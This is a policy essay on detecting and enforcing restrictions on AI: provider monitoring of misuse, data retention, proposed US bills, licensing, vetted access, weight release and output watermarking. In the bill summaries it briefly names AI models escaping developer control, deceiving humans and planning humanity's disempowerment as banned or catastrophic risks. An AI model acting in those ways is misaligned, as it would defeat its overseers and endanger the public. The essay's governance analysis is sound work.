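A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying the model file. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train its own Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It could see these exchanges because they went through its own service, but it can't see what people do with the Qwen models.

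### Use inside the developer

Developers can use their models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. Their staff can see this use immediately and often know its purpose, because they wrote the instructions. A government that tests only the public version will miss private uses such as unsafe research and large disinformation operations, two examples Baker and colleagues mention.

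Verifying a restriction on research would need even more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some aimed at secret projects and others at organisations that have declared high-risk work. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, including the loss of privacy.

The main difficulty is that the people who can see a violation work for the organisation the rule is meant to restrain. Whistleblowers can help when a project involves many employees, but Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would reliably reveal a small one. Koonin would require American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open those records to a government body.

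### What providers see of their customers

Providers of hosted models can sometimes see dangerous activity long before a government does. Anthropic discovered a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. United Nations investigators have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

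Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Detection came early compared with an official investigation, but by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

Providers can also see governments misusing their products. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. One Chinese religious affairs office had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Laboratories that study spyware seldom learn this much about a government's daily work.

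Single requests often reveal very little. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods used Claude to look up suppliers and ask for prices, and Anthropic found each request mundane by itself. In another case, a network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the apps were cheating their users.

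Biology is harder still, because a provider may see all of a scientist's requests and still be unsure of their purpose. Someone who redesigns a toxin may be trying to develop a painkiller. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that it couldn't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities was to limit them to trusted users. It did not claim that the scientists in its published cases meant any harm.

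These reports can't show what share of violators a provider catches. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts they knew a lot about. Nobody knows how many violators Anthropic never noticed, so the detection probability could be high or very low. Anthropic also selects the cases it publishes, and it competes with some of the companies it accuses.

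One provider may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse its models sometimes use other companies' models at different points in their work. Companies can share what they find, but a government generally learns of a case only if a provider decides to report it. A provider's ban on a user may not last. In one Anthropic case involving research to make a virus more dangerous, the operator of a banned service was back within days.

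### The effect of privacy arrangements

Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't review several weeks of requests later. Anthropic reports that such an arrangement hid the content of requests in the virus case.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It explained that some misuse can be detected only across many requests (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Businesses with sensitive data objected. In August OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention for its frontier models and announced a system to find patterns of misuse without exposing what customers had written (Vaughan-Nichols,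 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*).

Anthropic gave up its retention requirement in September and promised a similar system (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). That system was in public testing by late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). If these systems work, providers will be able to notice misuse without storing everyone's data. Proving the misuse may still be difficult unless they keep the requests that triggered the alert.

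Strict monitoring can also drive customers away. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are considering open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Suppose keeping records would let a provider detect 50% of violations instead of 30%. If more than 40% of violators moved to unmonitored models, the share detected overall would fall below 30%. Most companies that leave for privacy reasons are presumably law-abiding, so their departure alone wouldn't have this effect, but violators have the strongest reason to leave.

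### Use of downloaded models

Outsiders are more likely to notice a downloaded model if someone runs it on a large scale. Serving millions of people takes a data centre, which has an electricity supplier, staff and perhaps a landlord, while one person's use may take only a single computer. Baker and colleagues think that two of their layers, the chip features and the interception devices, might cover small uses of frontier models. But this would work only on chips fitted with the equipment, and extending it to home computers would be very intrusive.

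Providers of hosted models occasionally see some of this activity. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher using Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, and saw that the researcher had connected the software to another model on a private network.

### Koonin's sceptical case

Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks AI development can't be controlled globally because it is too hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can visit plants and measure materials, but an outsider can't tell whether a rented cluster is training a 70-billion-parameter language model or forecasting the weather. Koonin also argues that states break agreements when compliance becomes burdensome. In his view, authoritarian states could secretly ignore a treaty that democracies openly obeyed, and voters wouldn't accept restraint for long if it meant giving up better medicine and economic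 growth.

Koonin is largely right about model files, private use and smaller training runs, but overstates the case for the largest runs. A 70-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and the cloud company would at least know who had rented the cluster. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, although Koonin writes that AI has no physical chokepoints.

A state's interest in complying depends partly on how well it can detect violations by others. If it could catch a rival's secret training run early, it would have less reason to fear being the only one to comply. But a state that expected to win a decisive and lasting lead still wouldn't be persuaded, and Daley concedes that it would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

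Koonin still supports narrow agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons, and offers the screening of DNA orders as a model. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. They can do this without observing how the customer used AI, even if the customer designed the sequence on a home computer. A ban on asking a model for the design would be as hard to verify as a ban on any other private use of AI. Koonin warns that AI may weaken this screening by helping people design dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

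## Choosing a ban or a licence for frontier capabilities

Restrictions on older technologies mostly changed things that somebody other than the violator could see.

| | What the rules restricted | Who could see a breach | What changed | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encryption** | Exports of products with long keys | Officials, before a product went on sale | Popular products stayed weak for years | Determined users got strong encryption |
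| **Spyware** | Purchases by US agencies, and one vendor's attacks on WhatsApp | Laboratories, messaging companies and readers of public contracts | Courts restrained a vendor, and officials paused a contract | Most government customers stayed hidden |
| **Police surveillance tools** | Phone tracking without a warrant, and facial recognition in some cities | Police and prosecutors, and defendants if someone told them | Some police forces got warrants or stopped | Searches that never reached court |
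| **Biological weapons** | Development and possession | Insiders | Governments stopped claiming a right to them | The Soviet programme grew |

Biological weapons are the most dangerous technology in the table, yet there was no proof of the Soviet programme until someone defected. American export licences for encryption had a bigger effect on everyday behaviour than the ban on biological weapons did, because officials could check key lengths.

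### Four questions for a lawmaker

A lawmaker who wants to restrict an AI capability could ask four questions:

1. Can an observer tell the forbidden purpose from permitted ones? If so, the law can forbid that purpose and leave other uses alone.
2. If not, does the user depend on an earlier step that outsiders can see, such as a training run, a purchase or an account? The rule can then apply to that step.
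3. Does the violator have to display the result to gain from it? If so, courts or customers can refuse it.
4. Could society tolerate a violation that nobody detects? If not, the law has to keep the capability away from violators, because punishment would come too late.

The answers mostly show where a rule should apply. Whether it should be a ban or a licence depends largely on whether anyone legitimately needs what it restricts. The EU followed this reasoning with bomb ingredients when it kept licences for some chemicals but stopped licensing others that private individuals had no good reason to own.

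For encryption, the answers support investigating suspects rather than licensing everybody. Criminal messages look like lawful ones, free software defeats controls on sales, and society already tolerates some undetected criminal messages. France reached a similar conclusion after trying permits. For police tools, the answer to the third question supports excluding evidence and requiring disclosure. For biological weapons in 1972, the first three answers were mostly no, and an undetected violation could have been catastrophic. The procedure provides no good rule for that situation, and governments did not find one.

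These questions come from the same older cases, so it isn't surprising that they fit. Applying them to AI is a better test.

### A training run above a threshold

Outsiders can seldom tell what a developer intends during a large training run, because the finished model may help doctors, hackers or both. But they can detect the run, at least when it needs 10,000 chips or more. Most developers also have to show the model to sell it, though a company or an army could keep one for its own use. The rule should therefore apply to the training run. Because many lawful businesses depend on large models, lawmakers should require a licence rather than impose a ban, unless they think nobody can yet build such models safely.

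The disagreement between people who want a pause on AI development and people who support licensing has little to do with detection, because inspectors would look for the same buildings and ask for the same records under a pause or a licensing system.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a ban, a pause and a licence. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department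 to build or sell such systems.

Developers would have to submit plans before they started and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The head of the department would have full access to their data centres and computer systems, and could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

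The permits would probably be easier to enforce than the ban. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the chips and the length of the run, but whether a system outperforms people in "most" domains depends on which domains count. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar written before the bill was introduced, used a wider definition that included systems matching people across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to deceive humans. Existing chatbots can write convincing lies, so the department would have to decide how capable of deception a system must be for the ban to apply.

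The bill's threshold is a tenth of California's. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about a month, and 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would take nine or ten months. The smaller cluster would need about eight years to reach California's threshold. The lower threshold would cover more models, but it would also make illegal runs easier to hide.

The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for the worst offenders and ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry. The bans may deter some people more than their length suggests, because a secret project needs skilled engineers, who, like licensees, have lawful careers to lose.

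In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins reported that it was gaining support by November, and Democrats will have a majority from January 2027. But bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

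### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license the verifiers who audit AI developers, but developers could train and release models without a permit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and let it see their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

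The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

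Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, published by Politico on 16 October, that would make it harder for the government to intervene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

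Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

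In June, Anthropic had seemed to want more government power. Its framework proposed testing models much as the US government tests aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, gave its evaluator no power to block a release.

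The company has some reason to fear arbitrary decisions. An export-control directive from the Trump administration led it to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone, and it is still fighting one of the government's supply-chain designations in court. Requiring a court order would protect companies from hostile officials, but it would also protect a company whose model is dangerous. If officials couldn't prove the danger without revealing how to exploit it, they could face the same difficulty WhatsApp had with NSO.

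After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested, according to Hashim, that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Senate negotiators have discussed a third approach, in which developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and the government could block some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had published a text. By the end of that month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce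 Committee, said the committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

These proposals differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers produce 100 models, two of them dangerous. Evaluators clear 89 safe models, identify one dangerous one, and can't decide about the other ten, which include the second dangerous model. That model goes on sale along with the nine safe ones if the government has to prove danger, but all ten have to wait if developers have to prove safety.

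The second rule is better if releasing the dangerous model would do more harm than delaying the nine safe ones. That seems likely if the model could help someone start a pandemic, and unlikely if it could only help with petty fraud. The Sanders bill would put the burden of proof on developers, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would put it on the government. The FRONTIER Act eases the government's burden by letting the Secretary act on a preliminary finding and justify it later.

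### Arguments about licensing developers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. One of their reasons was that the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so more people can build one without permission. This is a strong argument against a licence meant to contain an ability forever, but a weaker one against a licence that covers only the newest abilities for a few years while governments and companies prepare defences.

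Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few large firms. Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they weigh more on small companies. If a licence cost $20 million, it would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Large firms might welcome licensing for this reason, and Altman's support for it is at least consistent with that.

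The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) exempts most developers from its strictest duties. A developer needs a licensed verifier only if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, had revenue above $5 billion over the previous three years, and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing wouldn't need a verifier, because it would have no revenue.

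The exemption would also spare that company from having to publish a safety framework, a duty that starts at $50 million in revenue. The company would still have to report serious safety incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its model. But someone would have to notice the danger first, and outsiders see very little of a company that sells nothing. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the rule on spending alone, which would still exempt small firms.

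The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, although they must account for more efficient training methods. As those methods improve, dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the rules.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge AI systems, as Guha and colleagues point out. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. They could also pay better salaries than a government agency.

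Licensing verifiers reduces the need for government expertise but doesn't remove it. Before issuing a licence, an official would have to find that every element of the verifier's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An official without the expertise to assess models may also struggle to evaluate a verifier's plan for doing so. The bill provides for expert panels, which could help if their members are independent of the industry.

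The verifier's incentives also matter, because the developer chooses which verifier to hire. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the government but certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

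Suppose a developer offers a verifier an extra 100 for a lenient report, and the verifier's licence is worth 900 in future business. If the verifier has a 20% chance of being caught and losing its licence, its expected loss is 180 and it should refuse. With no licence to lose, it might well accept. But if the chance of being caught is only 5%, the expected loss is 45, and the licence wouldn't deter it.

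A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has asked the Senate for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits. Government standards would limit how far verifiers could lower their own standards to win customers. But the government's standards could go out of date, so the legislature would need to let an agency revise them.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should cover the companies that develop frontier AI, instead of particular models or uses. A company's annual spending is easier to measure than a model's abilities, and its managers are responsible for security and for what staff do with unreleased models. Rules for companies are therefore a good way to govern internal use, which outsiders can't see. They work less well once a model has left the company, and they may miss a small firm that uses distillation to copy the abilities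 of a large firm's model. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, using computing power to identify a frontier model and a company's finances to decide how much supervision the company needs.

### Biological assistance from a hosted model

A scientist's requests to an AI model may not reveal whether they are for a medicine or a weapon. The scientist can use the results in secret, and one undetected success in making a weapon could kill a great many people. But users of a hosted model need an account, which the provider can refuse or close, so the best rule is to license access to the most dangerous abilities.

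A licence that admits only vetted users works partly by making the group of users smaller. Suppose a million people can use a model for advanced biology, and ten of them want a weapon. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 50,000 innocent people to catch nine attackers. If the provider admitted only 10,000 vetted scientists and one attacker got through, the detector would flag about 500 innocent people. Investigators might be able to look into 500 cases properly, but they could hardly look into 50,000.

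The licence would also deny access to nine of the ten attackers, whether or not anyone ever identified them. This matters more than the improvement in detection, because it would prevent harm without relying on deterrence. The remaining attacker would be a serious danger, since colleagues and investigators may trust someone who has passed the checks. Vetting can also fail, as it did when people preparing bomb attacks falsely claimed that they needed chemicals for their trade.

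A law can ban biological weapons and still license an AI capability that might help someone make one. Governments already do something similar with nuclear technology. A vetted scientist would have permission to use the capability to study dangerous proteins, but using the results for a weapon would remain a crime. Nobody could get a permit to make the weapon itself, which addresses some people's objection that a licence legitimises something the law should forbid.

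### Vetted access as a private licence

Developers have begun to license some abilities themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives fuller help with computer security to people who verify their identity. In April Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. As with biology, attackers and defenders make much the same requests, so the requester's identity can be more informative than the request.

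Private licensing has practical advantages. A developer can start licensing without waiting for a legislature, tighten the conditions within days, and monitor how customers use the model. It also knows more about the model than any agency does. A customer who needs the model for daily work has reason to follow the rules, because the developer can close the account without proving a crime.

The same freedom makes a private licence less fair. Developers generally have the same unchecked discretion over access to their models that troubled the judges in the *Bernstein* encryption case. A small security firm that a developer turns away may never learn why, while larger competitors use the model to find more flaws and win more customers.

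A private licence also binds only the developer's own customers. Suppose five companies with similar models each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an attacker. If their decisions are independent, an attacker who applies to all five has about a 41% chance of getting access from at least one. The companies could reduce this chance by sharing the names of people they had refused, but then a mistaken refusal by one could shut an innocent researcher out of all five.

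A government could set minimum checks for every provider and a right of appeal, and leave providers to handle the applications. This would avoid building a large new agency and stop a careless provider from winning customers by asking fewer questions. Providers would still have a commercial reason to approve doubtful customers, so an inspector would have to test some of their decisions, perhaps by submitting false applications.

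Vetting does little to prevent misuse by customers with the best credentials. A government agency would probably pass most identity checks, but Anthropic has found people linked to several governments using Claude for surveillance. Providers need to limit what such customers can do with a model as well as who can access it, and they may have no way to check whether customers on a closed military network comply.

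### The same assistance from a downloaded model

If the same biological assistance comes from a downloaded model, the answer to the second question changes, because users don't need an account that someone could close. The decision to release the model's weights is the last step at which an outsider can easily intervene.

Lawmakers should regulate the release of model weights. They could require a licence to publish the weights, granted only if the developer shows that the model gives little dangerous help even after users have removed its safeguards. Publishing the weights of a model that fails this test would be banned, but the developer could still host the model for vetted users.

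The FRONTIER Act would partly restrict the release of a model's weights. It lists such a release as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new public report on the model's risks. The Secretary could also forbid the release if the risk was imminent. An order issued after the release would be much less useful, because people would already have copies. A 45-day suspension suits a hosted model, which the developer can switch off and on again, but not weights that have already been released.

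A release licence would have a constitutional problem in the United States if courts treated model weights as speech, as some have treated source code. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to how officials decided licence applications, so a law with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review would be more likely to survive. The government would also need to show that the danger was serious enough to justify restricting publication.

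The hardest objection to this procedure is that severity should matter more than detectability. If a capability could kill millions, asking whether a ban would be easy to enforce may seem irresponsible. Severity can justify burdening thousands of honest researchers to stop one attacker, and forbidding a release because of a danger that is likely but not certain.

However, a secret use isn't easier to detect because the harm is severe. A legislature should probably ban asking an AI model on a home computer for a weapon design, since the ban would express the right judgement and let prosecutors act if they found evidence, but it would be a mistake to rely on the ban for protection. The more serious the harm, the stronger the case for regulating the release of models, and for screening DNA orders in case someone gets the design anyway.

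A release rule in one country doesn't stop developers in another. If a foreign company publishes an equally capable model, the domestic rule has only delayed the danger, while domestic researchers have lost a useful tool. The delay may still be worth a lot if governments use it to stock medicines and improve screening, but much less if the foreign model appears a month later. This is a good reason to seek an international agreement on releases, which outsiders could easily check because open releases are public.

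### Emotion recognition by an employer

Emotion recognition at work is a much less dangerous use, and the questions lead to a different answer. An outsider who sees the software running can't tell whether it is analysing workers or customers, and a manager can act on the scores without showing them to anybody. But the employer usually has to buy the software, and the vendor knows who its buyers are. An undetected violation may do a worker real harm, but society can tolerate missing a few violations here, which it couldn't with biological weapons.

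This combination supports a ban on using AI to measure workers' emotions, with checks on buyers and sellers. Most employers wouldn't lose much, since they have little legitimate need for such measurements. The EU's exceptions for medical and safety reasons cover the clearest needs, and its ban doesn't apply to software that only detects physical states such as a driver's fatigue.

The worry about legitimacy is a stronger reason to avoid a licence here. An employer with a permit could tell its staff that the authorities had approved the monitoring, and a worker who objected would seem to be objecting to something normal. When Congress questioned the acting head of ICE about spyware, part of his answer was that he had certified the tool. People can use a permit to defend a practice even when the official who granted it checked only a few narrow conditions.

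A ban would still need a way to find violations. The law could require vendors to record whether their software was analysing workers or customers, and require employers to declare buying it. An inspector could compare each vendor's list of buyers with the declarations, then check the logs at some of the companies.

Suppose that without these duties an employer has a 2% chance of a penalty of 1,000 and gains 100 from monitoring its staff. The expected penalty is 20, so the employer breaks the law. If inspectors visit a fifth of buyers and find half of the violations they look for in the logs, inspections add a 10% chance of detection. The combined chance is nearly 12%, which raises the expected penalty to about 118. This exceeds the gain of 100, so the employer now has a reason to comply even though the fine and the ban are unchanged.

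### Making detectability a legal requirement

Lawmakers can change how easy it is to detect the use of a capability. In 2023 the computer scientist Alistair Knott and colleagues proposed that a developer should have to provide a reliable way to detect a generative model's output before releasing it to the public. One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that a program can recognise. Another is for the provider to keep a record of what its model produces, so that people can check a suspicious text against it.

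In effect, the proposal makes a working detector a condition of the licence. Regulators could test the detector before release, without watching any users, and a developer without one would have to wait. The law would also create a new offence that is easier to prove than the original one, because a prosecutor who is unable to show why someone used a tool can still show that a required log is missing. Because this proxy rule can punish people who did nothing worse than keep poor records, the penalty for an honest mistake should be small.

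Marking AI outputs helps most when a forbidden use depends on deceiving someone about where the content came from. It could help a teacher whose pupils submit AI essays, or a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate. It would do little to stop someone from using a model to design a weapon, because the attacker doesn't need to pretend that a person wrote the design. A watermark shows that a model produced something but not whether the use is lawful, so a lawful advertisement and a fraudulent one could carry the same mark.

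A requirement to mark AI output is easier to impose on a hosted model, because the provider can add the mark after the user makes a request. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch the marking off, or use an older model that never had it. Determined violators would then have unmarked output, which people might trust more because they had learned to look for marks.

Logs can also expose sensitive information. A record of everything a company asks a model would be valuable to its competitors, and many customers have already objected to 30 days of storage. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring logs to contain only the facts an inspector needs. For emotion recognition, the log could record whose voice the software analysed and when, but leave out the scores. An inspector could then find a violation without reading a history of each worker's moods.

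For biology the log would need more detail, because the danger lies in the content of the requests. The provider could keep it encrypted and let investigators open it only after an alert and with a judge's approval. The rules for wiretaps are similar, but this record would exist before anyone was a suspect. Honest scientists would have to give up some privacy to get access, so the log would be easier to justify for a small group using the most dangerous capabilities than for everyone who asks a chatbot about biology.
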